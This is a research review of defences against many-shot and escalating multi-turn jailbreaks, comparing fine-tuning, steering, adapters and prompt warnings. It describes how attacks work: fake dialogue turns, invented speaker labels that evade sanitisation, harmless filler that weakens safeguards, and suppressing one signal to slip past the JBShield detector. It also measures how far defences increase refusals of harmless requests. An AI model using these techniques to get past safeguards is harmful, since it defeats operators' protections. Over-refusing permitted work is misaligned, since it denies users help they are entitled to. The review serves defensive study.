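A chat model reads a conversation as one long text in which special markers show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. If an attacker types these markers inside a single message, the model reads the invented dialogues as its own earlier turns. A company that hosts the model can strip the markers from everything users type, which is called input sanitisation. Attackers can get round this filter by inventing their own labels, such as the word "Assistant" in brackets, but the model has never learned to treat those labels as the start of a turn.

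Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned all the layers of Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot attacks with 8 to 65 fake exchanges in which the assistant either answered harmful questions or insulted the user. Half of the attacks used the real markers and half used invented ones. Every attack ended with a proper reply, and the training adjusted the model only on that reply. The other examples were ordinary conversations and a few number puzzles that the model had to solve by following examples, which were meant to preserve in-context learning.

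They tested the model on new attacks from the training sources and on harmful questions from two other collections. The table gives the share of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate after 48 fake exchanges, or 28 for the third collection of questions:

| | No defence | Sanitisation | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, same source as training | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
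| Harmful questions, second collection | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful questions, third collection | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Insults | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

Sanitisation alone stopped the harmful answers but not the insults. It may work less well on more capable models. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that an 8-billion-parameter model resists attacks that use invented labels partly because it can't tell that these attacks represent a dialogue, which a larger model could probably work out.

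They also measured the slope of the attack curve, which is the change in the logarithm of the model's resistance for each doubling of the number of examples. A negative slope means that resistance falls as examples are added. For insults, the slope was −0.013 with or without sanitisation and +0.001 after fine-tuning. For the two unfamiliar collections of questions, fine-tuning made the slope slightly positive, so longer attacks were marginally less effective. The slope stayed negative after fine-tuning only for questions from the training source. For those questions it was −0.022 with sanitisation alone, −0.011 with fine-tuning alone and −0.013 with both.

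They estimate from that remaining slope that attacks on the fine-tuned model would start to work at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They describe this as about four times the model's context window, which they give as 8,192 tokens. But that is the limit of the older Llama 3 8B. Llama 3.1 8B can read 128,000 tokens, and the SafeEnd researchers ran attacks of 256 examples on it. If the estimate is right, an attack long enough to defeat the fine-tuned model would fit well within its context window. The estimate is rough because it extends a line fitted to at most 48 examples, but anyone with the fine-tuned model could test it directly.

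Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their flatter curves to the invented labels in the training data. Without those labels, the fine-tuned model didn't generalise beyond the kind of attack it was trained on. Scale may also have contributed, since Anil and colleagues tested larger models with hundreds of examples.

They also tried two methods that they later abandoned. First, they steered the model with directions that distinguish its own text from the user's, hoping that it would recognise the fake replies as someone else's. Every version was either too weak to stop the attack or so strong that it also disrupted ordinary in-context learning. Adding these directions to fine-tuning didn't reliably work better than fine-tuning alone. The second method trained the model to predict the fake assistant's harmful replies as well as the proper one at the end. This flattened the curve very well, but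 they dropped it because the model might have been learning to produce such replies itself.

The final method had mild side effects. In a test of in-context learning, the model saw up to 64 strings of ones and zeros, each followed by the matching words for odd and even, and had to continue the pattern without instructions. The fine-tuned model did as well as the original. It refused significantly fewer harmless prompts that sound harmful, and about as many harmful ones as before. Its average score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, went from 7.85 to 7.73, a difference well within the noise.

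Fine-tuning had a small downside in long harmless conversations. When judge models compared the two models' replies side by side, they preferred the original model's 52% to 59% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 18% to 23%. The fine-tuned model wrote plainer prose with fewer lists and explanations. When the judges rated each reply separately, they found no significant difference in appropriateness. Ackerman and Panickssery expect that training on more, and more varied, ordinary conversations would reduce the change in style.

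### Teaching the model where conversations go wrong

In a many-shot attack, the model only has to get its last reply right. An escalation attack may already be succeeding several turns earlier, when the model gives a harmless answer that the next message builds on. Training only on the final turn would leave those earlier answers unchanged.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MTSA*, judge each reply by how the conversation ends. They first fine-tuned an attacking model to plan its next message before writing it. In each of three rounds, this attacker held conversations of up to five turns with the model they wanted to protect, using 600 harmful goals, and the training also included 1,000 harmless prompts. Wherever a reply was harmful, they produced a safer version and let both versions of the conversation run to the end. A scoring model then rated each ending for safety and helpfulness. The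 loss compares the two replies, r and r′:

loss = ((1/η) · [Δ(r) − Δ(r′)] − [R(r) − R(r′)])²

Δ(r) is the logarithm of how much training has multiplied the probability of reply r, R(r) is the score of the conversation that followed it, and η sets how much the model may change in one round. Suppose η is 1, and the conversation scores 0.9 after the safer reply r and 0.2 after the other reply r′. The loss is zero when Δ(r) exceeds Δ(r′) by 0.7, so the odds of choosing the safer reply over the other have about doubled. If both conversations had scored the same, training would not change the odds, however suspicious one of the replies looked. After each round, the attacker also trains on its own successes, so it keeps looking for new weaknesses.

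Yan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *MUSE*, find the dangerous turns by search. An attacking model explores a tree of possible conversations with Llama 3 8B and records how often the branches after each turn end in a jailbreak. If that share exceeds a threshold, the turn enters the training data, even when the reply at that point isn't harmful. The model itself writes a safer version of each reply, and the training uses a standard method called direct preference optimisation (DPO):

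loss = −log σ(β · [Δ(safe) − Δ(unsafe)])

Here σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds. With β at 1, the loss starts at 0.69 and falls to 0.22 once training has doubled the probability of the safe reply and halved that of the unsafe one.

For their image-reading models, Hu and colleagues went on from imitation to reinforcement learning. The models first imitated 12,934 filtered conversations. They then practised on 2,000 more, in which a tutor model scored every reply and wrote the next attack in response to it. The reward for a whole conversation combines its worst turn with its average:

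reward = λ · (lowest turn score) + (1 − λ) · (average turn score)

With λ at 0.5, a conversation that scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 averages 0.7 but gets a reward of only 0.4, while one that scores 0.7 at every turn gets a reward of 0.7. The model therefore can't make up for one harmful answer with several good ones.

The table shows some of the results, with a before-and-after comparison in each row. Differences between rows are weak evidence of which method is best. ActorAttack is an automated attack that approaches a harmful subject through related people and ideas. SafeMT is a collection of multi-turn attacks on image-reading models.

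| Training method | Model | Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTSA | Zephyr 7B | Its own trained attacker | 74.5% | 23.5% |
| MTSA | Zephyr 7B | ActorAttack | 43.5% | 12.5% |
| MUSE | Llama 3 8B | Its own search attack | 36.0% | 1.5% |
| MUSE | Qwen2.5 7B | Its own search attack | 78.5% | 47.5% |
| MUSE | Qwen2.5 7B | ActorAttack | 57.0% | 14.5% |
| SaFeR-Steer | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | SafeMT, 2 turns | 25.6% | 6.2% |
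| SaFeR-Steer | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | SafeMT, 8 turns | 33.5% | 20.8% |

All three methods helped against attacks that weren't in their training data, but the gains were uneven. MUSE trained every model on conversations with Llama 3 8B. After training, its search attack almost never worked on that model, and the success rate fell from 44.5% to 5.5% on the larger Llama 3 70B, but the attack still succeeded nearly half the time on Qwen. The weak points in a conversation may differ between model families, in which case developers would have to rerun the search for each one.

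The evidence that the early turns matter is also mixed. Ordinary DPO had already cut the search attack's success on Llama 3 8B from 36.0% to 3.5%, so MUSE's version lowered it by only two more percentage points. The largest difference was on Qwen, where ActorAttack succeeded 38.5% of the time after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after MUSE.

In the SafeMT results, training helped less as conversations got longer. It cut the attack success rate by about three quarters at two turns but by less than two fifths at eight. The trained model's rate rose from 6.2% at two turns to 16.7% at four, 17.7% at six and 20.8% at eight, even though its training included conversations of up to ten turns. The untrained model's rate peaked at four turns and then declined.

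Guo and colleagues count an attack as successful only when GPT-4o gives the reply the highest of five harm scores, which excludes partly harmful replies. In one of their published examples, GPT-4o gave a score of 2 to a reply in which the trained model writes that it can't condone malicious activity and then starts to list the stages of a data theft.

### Over-refusal after multi-turn training

The evidence on over-refusal is the weakest. Guo and colleagues report that XSTest scores, where lower is better, fell from 0.283 to 0.231 on Zephyr and from 0.340 to 0.252 on Llama 2 7B. They also report that the rate of mistaken refusals rose by 5.62%, and they don't reconcile the two results.

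Yan and colleagues test maths, general knowledge, science questions and conversation, and find no significant decline, although Llama 3 8B's MT-Bench conversation score fell from 7.14 to 6.71. None of these tests measures refusals of harmless requests. In SafeEnd's test of a model trained with MUSE, such refusals roughly tripled.

Hu and colleagues report large gains in helpfulness, with the 3B model's pass rate in multi-turn conversations rising from 27.1% to 70.3%. But their judge counts a correct refusal as helpful, so a model can raise its score by refusing well. We can't tell from this figure whether the model also refuses requests it should answer.

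### Training on good conduct instead of attacks

In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) trained small adapters on harmful requests, contrasting refusals with successful jailbreaks. These adapters generalised poorly to jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. Lowet and Kurzeja then trained adapters on documents about an AI that behaves well under pressure, with no harmful requests or jailbreaks.

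The documents were based on Claude's constitution, the text in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants its models to have. Claude Opus 5 extracted principles from it, invented situations that tested each one, and wrote a document about each situation. About 2,000 of the documents are conversations in which a user asks an AI for advice on a dilemma, such as whether to break a rule to reach a reasonable goal more easily. Another 16,300 are short stories about an AI character who sets boundaries or stays calm in a difficult exchange. Claude scored every document, and filters removed weak ones and any that mentioned Claude or Anthropic.

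Lowet and Kurzeja then built a second corpus in the same way, starting from an invented handbook on careful work. The handbook has sections such as "Mistakes and spoiled work" but contains nothing about ethics, honesty, harm or AI. The corpus's documents deal with gardening, travel, home repair and the like. Each corpus has about 18,000 documents and 45 million tokens. The two are similarly varied and differ mainly in whether the text is about values.

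The researchers trained two kinds of add-on on each corpus, using the ordinary objective of predicting the next token. One is a low-rank adapter, known as a LoRA. It changes a weight matrix W by adding the product of two much thinner matrices:

W ← W + α · B · A

In Qwen3.5-4B, the main test model, the adapter changes eight weight matrices W. Each has 2,560 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 10.5 million numbers. For each W, B has 4 columns and A has 4 rows, so together they hold 26,624 numbers, about 0.25% as many. The strength α is 1 during training.

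The other kind, which they call a ReLU steer, acts on activations:

h ← h + α · ReLU(w · h + b) · v

As in ordinary steering, v is the direction of the push. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone, so the learned weights w and b decide both whether to push and how hard. For example, in a model with two numbers per activation, w might be (1, −1) and b might be −1. An activation of (5, 1) then gives 5 − 1 − 1 = 3, so the push is 3v. An activation of (2, 4) gives −3, which ReLU turns into zero, so there is no push. Training finds w, b and v together for every layer, whereas the gated methods described earlier rely on a separately built detector.

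### Subtracting the control

The handbook adapters made the model less safe. Two fixed templates that tell the model to invert its refusals succeeded 56.0% of the time without any defence, and about 94% of the time with a ReLU steer trained on the handbook corpus. Other researchers have also found that fine-tuning on harmless text can weaken safety training. An adapter trained on synthetic documents partly learns their tone and format, and moving the model towards that style seems to weaken its safeguards.

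The constitution corpus presumably has the same side effect, because it came from the same process. Lowet and Kurzeja therefore subtract the handbook adapter from the constitution adapter, to cancel the shared style and keep the values. With C for the constitution and K for the control, the change to the weights is:

ΔW = B_C · A_C − B_K · A_K

The operator then uses W + α · ΔW. For the ReLU steers, they subtract the two pushes, because subtracting the numbers inside the ReLU would not give a meaningful result:

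h ← h + α · [f_C(h) − f_K(h)]

Here f is the full push that each steer would make on its own. The researchers call the resulting difference objects constitutional adapters.

Two checks count against the explanation that the handbook adapter merely learned not to refuse, so that subtracting it just adds refusal. The directions of the handbook steers are orthogonal to the refusal direction, and applying a handbook adapter in reverse (α = −1) also weakened the model's defences. Subtracting it helps only in combination with the constitution adapter.

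### Results on Qwen3.5-4B

To test escalation attacks, Lowet and Kurzeja used an open model stripped of its own refusals as the attacker. It ran Crescendo with ten turns and up to ten retries for each harmful goal, and ActorAttack with no fixed limit. The table gives the success rates of both attacks, together with the rate of mistaken refusals on XSTest and scores on tests of coding and tool use. For the trained objects, each figure is the average of three training runs:

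| Defence | Crescendo | ActorAttack | Harmless prompts refused | Coding | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 95.0% | 5.0% | 45.8% | 78.3% |
| Safety system prompt | 96.0% | 90.1% | 10.3% | 44.4% | 76.9% |
| Refusal steering | 90.9% | 88.1% | 15.1% | 43.9% | 77.4% |
| Constitution LoRA | 88.6% | 77.0% | 22.0% | 21.4% | 60.8% |
| Constitution ReLU steer | 86.3% | 76.4% | 25.1% | 35.3% | 49.7% |
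| Difference LoRA | 75.3% | 58.8% | 24.3% | 25.0% | 64.0% |
| Difference ReLU steer | 83.9% | 51.0% | 25.8% | 38.1% | 65.2% |

Averaged over the two attacks, the constitution objects improved the defence by about 15 percentage points. The difference objects improved it by about 30, more than three times the gain from refusal steering. But the defence was so weak to begin with that most attacks still succeeded. With the difference LoRA, three quarters of Crescendo attacks succeeded.

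Refusal steering worked much better when the attacker couldn't build up a conversation. Against PAIR, an attack that rewrites a single prompt up to 15 times per goal, it cut the success rate from 44.3% to 3.7%, about as far as the difference LoRA did. Against Crescendo, it cut the rate by only 8 percentage points. This fits Bullwinkel and colleagues' finding that signals learned on single prompts miss the harm when an attack escalates. The constitution steers are at right angles to the refusal direction, so they appear to work through something other than the usual refusal signal.

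Results varied widely between training runs. The three difference ReLU steers reduced Crescendo's success by 3.5, 14.3 and 28.2 points, and their over-refusal on XSTest rose in the same order, by 11.3, 19.7 and 31.5 points. Some of the variation therefore came from a stronger push towards refusal. The difference LoRAs followed this pattern less closely. The run with the smallest rise in over-refusal, 7.1 points, was the second best against Crescendo.

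Lowet and Kurzeja report that the difference objects and refusal steering raised over-refusal by 10 to 18 points overall. That range combines XSTest with OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that the undefended model already refused 76.4% of the time, leaving limited room for an increase. On XSTest alone, the difference objects raised refusals by about 20 points.

Maths and general knowledge scores fell by only a few points, but the difference LoRA cut the coding score by almost half. The researchers describe the loss as moderate, which seems to understate it for a model that people use to write code. The difference ReLU steer lowered the coding score much less and defended better against ActorAttack, but worse against Crescendo.

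The adapters also changed behaviour unrelated to jailbreaks. In simulated conversations with deluded users, a judge rated how far the model reinforced the delusion on a scale from 1 to 10. The average rating fell from 8.6 to about 3 with the difference ReLU steer. Refusal steering lowered it to almost the same level, so this improvement doesn't depend on the constitution.

### Book text before the attack

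An adapter acts on every token, unlike a system prompt. To test whether this difference matters as contexts grow, Lowet and Kurzeja inserted up to 65,536 tokens of *The Horse in History*, a 1908 book, between the system prompt and the attack.

Without any book text as padding, system prompts defended about as well as the adapters. Their advantage over no system prompt shrank as the padding got longer, and eventually the model did worse with a system prompt than without one. The constitution and difference objects and refusal steering kept working at every length, so the benefit probably comes from acting on every token, whatever the direction of the push. The undefended model's success rate against the attack didn't rise or fall steadily with length. It was 44.8% with no book text, 52.5% with 8,192 tokens and 35.9% with 65,536.

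The experiment tests distance from the instructions more than the accumulation of compliant examples or concessions by the model. The padding, a book about horses, contains neither, and the researchers didn't run a many-shot attack. They used only the refusal-inverting templates, because the padding changed the undefended model's results too much on the other single-prompt attacks. They also left the system prompt at the start, so an operator who repeated it later in the conversation, as Li and colleagues did, might lose much less protection than these results suggest.

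### Adjusting the strength

Because a constitutional adapter is separate from the model, the operator can change its strength, α, without retraining. Lowet and Kurzeja tested strengths from 0.5 to 1.25 and found a smooth trade-off, in which higher strengths stopped more attacks but caused more refusals of harmless requests. The difference LoRA offered a better trade-off against multi-turn attacks than refusal steering at every strength tested. The difference ReLU steer did so only at strengths of 1 and above, where over-refusal was higher.

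They suggest that a company could raise the adapter's strength for users or sessions that a monitor has flagged, instead of ending the conversation. This would limit over-refusal and the loss of coding ability to a small share of users, but the stronger protection would depend on the monitor, which may miss an escalation attack. Running the adapter at a moderate strength for everyone avoids that dependence but exposes all users to some over-refusal and loss of coding ability.

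The adapters can also be trained on a base model, before any chat training, and then added to the finished chat model without further adjustment. On Qwen, Llama and Gemma, these transferred adapters worked about as well overall as adapters trained directly on the chat model and often did less damage to the model's abilities. The directly trained adapters defended better against multi-turn attacks, especially on Qwen, so a developer mainly worried about those attacks might prefer them.

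The gains were somewhat smaller and less consistent on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and Nemotron 3 Nano 4B. On Llama, the difference ReLU steer produced degenerate text in tests that involved simulated tools. Lowet and Kurzeja trained only one set of adapters for each of these models. Three runs on Qwen gave Crescendo reductions from 3.5 to 28.2 points, so one run per model isn't enough to separate the model's effect on the shortfall from chance. They also didn't test attackers who optimise against the adapter, or any model with more than 8 billion parameters.

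## Whether protection lasts as contexts grow and attackers adapt

Most of the defences described so far lower the success of some attack at some length, but they differ in what happens when the attacker adds more text. A defence may only increase the number of examples an attack needs, in which case the attacker has to write a longer prompt, or it may stop extra examples from making the attack more effective. Anil and colleagues measured attacks with up to 205 examples, or nearly 70,000 tokens. If a defence quadrupled the number of examples needed, the prompt would grow to about 280,000 tokens and still fit in the million-token contexts that some models already offered in 2024.

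### Training on the attack itself

Ordinary safety training had raised the curve in the 2024 experiments without making it less steep, so Anil and colleagues tried training on many-shot attacks. They prepared conversations with one to ten fake exchanges, covering all eight combinations of harmful or harmless example questions, example answers and final questions. The reply the model had to learn was always harmless. After supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model to imitate these replies, they attacked the model with up to 30 examples.

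The height of the curve rose, so a harmful request with no examples before it was less likely to succeed. The steepness hardly changed, so further examples reduced the model's resistance about as quickly as before. The floor K did not rise significantly either, though a rise could have stopped even very long attacks.

A second measurement helps explain this. The researchers also filled the context with examples of good conduct and found that, after enough training, these no longer made a harmless reply more likely, because the model had already learned to give one without them. Harmful examples still had the same effect as before. The training had changed the model's default answer but not its ability to learn a harmful one from the context.

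Reinforcement learning had the same effect. The researchers trained a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family, replacing the usual harmlessness prompts with many-shot attacks of up to ten examples. This raised the curve's height but didn't change its steepness, even when the attacks made up as much as half of all training prompts. In a summary for Anthropic, Anil and colleagues wrote that fine-tuning of this kind had "merely delayed the jailbreak".

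*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* reported a much flatter curve a year later, and differences in attack length may explain part of the disagreement. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks with at most ten examples and tested on up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks with 8 to 65 examples and tested on at most 48, so no test attack was longer than the longest in training. Nobody has shown that their model's curve stays flat beyond the lengths used in training.

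Short sweeps can mislead for another reason. Anil and colleagues found that a modified power law sometimes fits better, especially when there are few examples:

NLL(n) = C · (1 + n/n꜀)⁻ᵅ + K

The new number n꜀ is roughly where the decline begins. The curve is almost flat well below n꜀ and follows the ordinary power law well above it. Suppose C is 8, α is 0.5, K is zero and n꜀ is 100. Resistance is 7.96 after one example and 6.58 after 48, a loss of 17%. It falls to 2.41 after 1,000 examples, a loss of 70%, and reaches the illustrative breaking point of 1 after 6,300. In a test that stopped at 48 examples, a defence that raised n꜀ would therefore appear to flatten the curve, although it had only postponed the decline.

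### Warnings around the prompt

Anil and colleagues had more success adding text to Claude 2.0's prompt. One method placed 20 harmful questions with refusals before the attack. The other placed text on both sides of the attack. A paragraph before it warned the model that the next question might be a trick but might also be harmless, and a sentence after it reminded the model to reply only if doing so didn't conflict with its principles.

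With 205 examples, the attack succeeded 61% of the time without a defence, 54% with the refusals and 2% with the warnings. The warnings also kept success low at the shorter lengths tested, down to eight examples. The paper's main text says these requests involved deception, but its appendix describes 256 questions from every category of harm. The appendix fits the 61% figure better, because in the main experiment, deception requests succeeded 73% of the time with 205 examples and the average over the four categories was 59%.

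The 20 refusals were probably too far from the reply, like a SafeEnd exchange at the start of the context. For the same reason, the closing reminder was probably the more useful half of the warning, but Anil and colleagues didn't test the halves separately. They also left over-refusal for future work, and warning a model that it may be facing a trick could well make it refuse more harmless questions.

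Their evidence that the warnings last is weaker than the drop to 2% suggests. In this test they counted successful attacks instead of measuring the probability of a harmful answer, so resistance could have weakened without changing the count, as it could have with SafeEnd's flat line.

### Harmless and meaningless filler

All of this work treats the harmful examples as the cause of the damage. Kim and colleagues found that harmless and placeholder text can weaken safeguards too, which gives reason to doubt this assumption. They also tested ordinary prose and a single exchange repeated hundreds of times as filler.

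To separate the number of examples from the length of the prompt, the researchers built three harmful collections in which 128, 512 or 2,048 examples took up the same 128,000 tokens. Attack success varied with prompt length, and the number of examples only changed where the dip in the middle of the curve began. On the Llama models, repeating one harmless exchange consistently worked better than using a varied set of harmful ones. Prose also worked, but its first peak came at roughly 4,000 to 16,000 tokens instead of 512 to 1,024.

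They also tested Llama 3.1 8B before its chat training. As in-context learning predicts, harmful examples weakened it and harmless ones did little. After chat training, the harmful examples worked less well and the harmless ones better. Meta reports that it had trained Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks. Perhaps that training taught the model to resist the attack pattern it had seen but left it vulnerable to other kinds of long prompt. Kim and colleagues say only that the reversal needs more study.

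If they are right, a defence meant to cancel harmful examples may have nothing to cancel. Placeholder text teaches no harmful behaviour, so SafeEnd's theory doesn't explain why the model weakens or why a refusal should help. SafeEnd may still work if its effect comes from placing a refusal right before the reply. Fine-tuning on many-shot attacks has a more direct problem, because Ackerman and Panickssery's attack data contained only harmful answers and insults, with no placeholder text. Their filter for turn markers would also find none in a page of prose.

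Capping, constant refusal steering and adapters have the advantage of acting on every token, so they don't depend on what the filler contains. Gated methods need the request to still look harmful after 100,000 tokens of other text, and Bosco and Srinivasan's test with 256 extra sentences covers only a small part of that length.

These conclusions are limited because every test with harmless or meaningless filler also opened with an instruction giving the model a malicious secret role. When Kim and colleagues used a safe instruction with harmful examples, the models mostly resisted until close to the maximum length. Filler may therefore strengthen a jailbreak already in the prompt more than it creates one. If so, a defence against the role instruction, such as the cap, might remove much of the problem without addressing length, but nobody has tried it on these prompts.

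### What researchers have varied

The table lists what researchers varied to see whether a defence keeps working, and what they measured at each point.

| Defence | Varied | Range | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation capping | Nothing | – | No curve |
| Refusal gate (*ALTSTEER*) | Earlier turns | 0 or 1 harmless exchange | How often the gate opened |
| Refusal steering (in Lowet and Kurzeja) | Filler | 0 to 65,536 tokens | Attack success |
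| Warnings (Anil and colleagues) | Examples | 8 to 205 | Attack success |
| SafeEnd | Examples | 32 to 256 | Attack success |
| Fine-tuning on attacks (Anil and colleagues) | Examples | Up to 30 | Probability of harmful answers |
| Fine-tuning on attacks (Ackerman and Panickssery) | Examples | Up to 48 | Probability of harmful answers |
| SaFeR-Steer | Turns | 2 to 8 | Attack success |
| Constitutional adapters | Filler | 0 to 65,536 tokens | Attack success |

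Evidence on how protection changes with context length is most clearly missing for activation capping. Lu and colleagues tested it on single questions and four replayed conversations, none of which varies length while holding the attack fixed. Barrier steering lacks this evidence too, because each of the ten attacks it was tested on is a single prompt.

Prompts with the same number of examples can also differ greatly in length. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* reports average prompt lengths of about 1,600 to 5,300 tokens with SafeEnd. If those averages describe attacks with 32 examples, 256 examples of the same size would take about 13,000 to 43,000 tokens. Anil and colleagues needed nearly 70,000 tokens for 205 examples. Kim and colleagues saw attack success rise again near 128,000 tokens, and the table has no measurement near that length for any defence.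 The adapters' line over book text is flat, but it stops at half that length.

No study measures all four approaches together as the context grows. Lowet and Kurzeja's filler experiment comes closest, since it tests refusal steering, system prompts and trained adapters on the same model at the same lengths. But it leaves out the cap and tests added text only at the start of the context. The SafeEnd researchers compared their method with five others, but when they varied the number of examples, they plotted only SafeEnd and the undefended models.

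### Attackers who change tactics

Attackers can undo some of a defence's benefit without knowing anything about it. Anil and colleagues combined many-shot prompts with another published jailbreak and found that a harmful answer became more likely at every prompt length. They also changed the labels that mark the speakers, as an attacker might do to avoid a monitor. This changed the height of the curve relating prompt length to the likelihood of a harmful answer, but its steepness stayed about the same, and the changed prompts were, if anything, more effective. In a separate test on the HarmBench requests, prompts with 128 examples succeeded 31% of the time against Claude 2.0, and combining them with other jailbreaks raised that to around 40%. The best of the other automated attacks tested succeeded 2% of the time.

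Anil and colleagues therefore doubt that extra height is a long-term solution, though they accept that it might be enough for a model with a short context.

Ordinary safety tests can also miss a loss of robustness in defences that work on activations. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) applied five steering methods meant to reduce over-refusal to four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They chose the training examples so that the models would still refuse harmful requests. They tested the models on plain harmful requests and on 2,500 combinations of a harmful request with a known jailbreak.

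On Llama 3.1 8B, the simplest method, a difference between average activations, lowered the safety score on plain requests from 0.97 to 0.93, which wasn't statistically significant. Under jailbreaks, it lowered the score from 0.55 to 0.27. The five methods reduced the model's robustness to jailbreaks by between 35% and 55%. The other models lost less, but robustness fell in every case, and the methods that reduced over-refusal most also tended to reduce robustness most.

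To see why, Goyal and Daumé plotted the activations of one model. Harmful requests with a jailbreak in front lay much closer to harmless requests than to plain harmful ones. Steering that encourages the model to answer anything in the harmless region therefore also encourages it to answer these jailbreak requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues found a similar overlap in Crescendo conversations, and the overlap kept a detector from recognising the harmful reply.

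These steering methods push towards compliance, so the study doesn't show that a push towards refusal or towards the Assistant also weakens a model. The study also used fixed attack prompts that weren't adapted to get around the steering. But the result matters for anyone who would add a second correction to offset a defence's over-refusal. The combination could pass every test on plain requests and still lose much of the protection the first method added.

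### Attackers who know the defence

The JBShield defence measures two signals in a model's activations, one for harmful content and one for the kind of manipulation typical of a jailbreak. It flags a prompt only when both exceed their thresholds. Its developers reported that, in some settings, attacks designed to weaken these signals never succeeded.

In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) tested JBShield on Llama 3 8B against an attacker with full access to the model and the defence. When the attacker targeted only the model's refusal, at most 6.1% of attacks got through, because the detector caught nearly all of them. When the attacker also targeted the detector, an average of 46.2% got through across five configurations, with a maximum of 53.4%. A version of JBShield that also steers the model's activations did better but still let through up to 30.7%. Recalibrating the detector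 with different numbers of prompts didn't close the gap. The weakness is in the detection rule, which requires two signals, so an attack can evade it by suppressing either one.

Their replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification, measures how closely the activations align with the refusal direction at several layers and tokens, which gives 15 numbers per prompt. It raises an alarm when the combination of these numbers is unusual, as measured by the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the numbers normally vary together.

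For example, suppose that alignment at each of two layers averages 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that the two normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. A prompt that scores 0.5 at both layers has a distance of about 1.0. A prompt that scores 0.1 at one layer and 0.5 at the other has a distance of about 4.5, although each score is still only one standard deviation from the average. In the real tests, the median distance was 2.7 for harmless prompts and for plain harmful ones, and 7.1 for the prompts that had beaten JBShield.

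Derya and Sunar then attacked their own defence with full knowledge of how it worked. The best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. They argue that the attacker's two goals conflict, since a successful jailbreak has to suppress the refusal signal while keeping its pattern across the layers looking normal.

That is encouraging, but the tests covered one model and no long contexts, so they provide little evidence about attacks that build up gradually. The detector also looks for unusual prompts and relies on the model to refuse undisguised harmful ones. If a Crescendo conversation makes the final request resemble an ordinary harmless one, as Bullwinkel and colleagues' results suggest, the detector may find nothing unusual. A long, legitimate conversation might be flagged just because it differs from the short prompts used for calibration.

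Other representation-level defences have failed too. Derya and Sunar cite Schwinn and Geisler, who broke both published circuit-breaker models every time by manipulating the numbers that represent the input, which requires access to the model's weights. They also cite Bailey and colleagues, whose attacks got past detectors that read thousands of activation values, so reading more of a model's internals is evidently not enough to make a detector safe.

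### Which defences have faced an adaptive attacker

Barrier steering is the only run-time method described earlier with a published result against an attack adapted to it. That attack succeeded far more often than known attacks on three of the four models.

The automated attackers used against MTSA and MUSE adapt to the model's behaviour, but they start without a description of the defence. In these cases, having one would amount to knowing the training data.

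Lowet and Kurzeja's attackers also rewrote their messages in response to refusals, but the researchers didn't optimise an attack against the constitutional adapters. They left this out because they expect a company to add the adapters to a model it runs on its own servers, where outsiders can't see the weights. That assumption is reasonable for that use but less reassuring for a model whose weights are public. Even a closed model isn't fully shielded, since attack strings developed on open models sometimes work on closed ones.

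SafeEnd has been tested against Crescendo and X-Teaming, which both adjust to the model's replies, but not against an attacker who knows about the fixed refusal. An attacker could learn the exchange without access to the model, because it is published and identical for every user. The SafeEnd paper recommends tests with more adaptive adversaries. Anil and colleagues ran no such test on their warnings. The cap has been tested only on prepared persona prompts and scripted replays, so it has the least evidence here too.

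### A test that would settle the question

Researchers would have to run all four approaches on the same models, at the same lengths, against the same attacks and the same adaptive attacker. Llama 3.1 8B is a convenient place to start because separate teams have already run gated refusal steering, SafeEnd, fine-tuning on many-shot attacks and constitutional adapters on it, leaving only the cap to be run. Building the Assistant Axis with Lu and colleagues' method would take 330,000 responses from 275 roles, plus the default Assistant's responses, which is manageable for a model of this size. Researchers would then have to test a larger model, since larger models learn faster from examples.

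The researchers would test each defence on harmful examples, harmless examples, meaningless filler and escalating conversations, at lengths from a few hundred tokens to 128,000. They would need to record attack success rates as well as the probability of a harmful answer, because that probability covers only the particular answer they chose. A defence could lower it by changing the model's wording and still let a differently worded harmful answer through.

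They would also have to tune every defence to the same rate of over-refusal before comparing them. Otherwise the method that pushes the model hardest towards refusal would score best by refusing more of everything. An attacker with a fixed budget would then try to beat each defence, first knowing how it works but with access only to the text interface, then with access to the weights.

Such a test could also show what the attacks weaken. If the cap's curve on many-shot prompts fell as steeply as the undefended model's, while the curves for refusal steering and adapters stayed flat, that would be strong evidence that a model can stay in the Assistant persona throughout a many-shot attack and still comply.

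## What the defences cost in legitimate role-play and long conversations

A defence against long attacks also has to leave long harmless conversations alone, and the four approaches interfere with them in different ways. Refusal steering and trained adapters mainly make the model refuse more harmless requests, which researchers can count. Constitutional adapters raised such refusals on XSTest by about 20 percentage points, while SafeEnd left them almost unchanged. Defences that hold a model to its assistant identity may cause losses that are harder to count, such as a less convincing character, a less distinctive narrator or a colder reply to someone in distress.

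### Harmless messages that move the model

To find out what moves a model away from the Assistant, Lu and colleagues grouped the 15,000 user messages from their simulated conversations by meaning. They then looked at which groups came just before the lowest and highest positions on the Assistant Axis. Four kinds of message preceded the lowest positions:

- pressure on the model to reflect on its own workings, such as a complaint that it is still hedging
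- demands that it describe its inner experience
- requests to write in a particular voice, such as making a passage rougher and more ironic
- emotional disclosure, such as a user's account of how their hands shook in a pottery class

Bounded tasks, technical questions, how-to questions and requests to edit a text kept the model close to the Assistant persona. A writer's request for tighter wording therefore barely moves the model, but a request for an ironic narrator moves it away from that persona.

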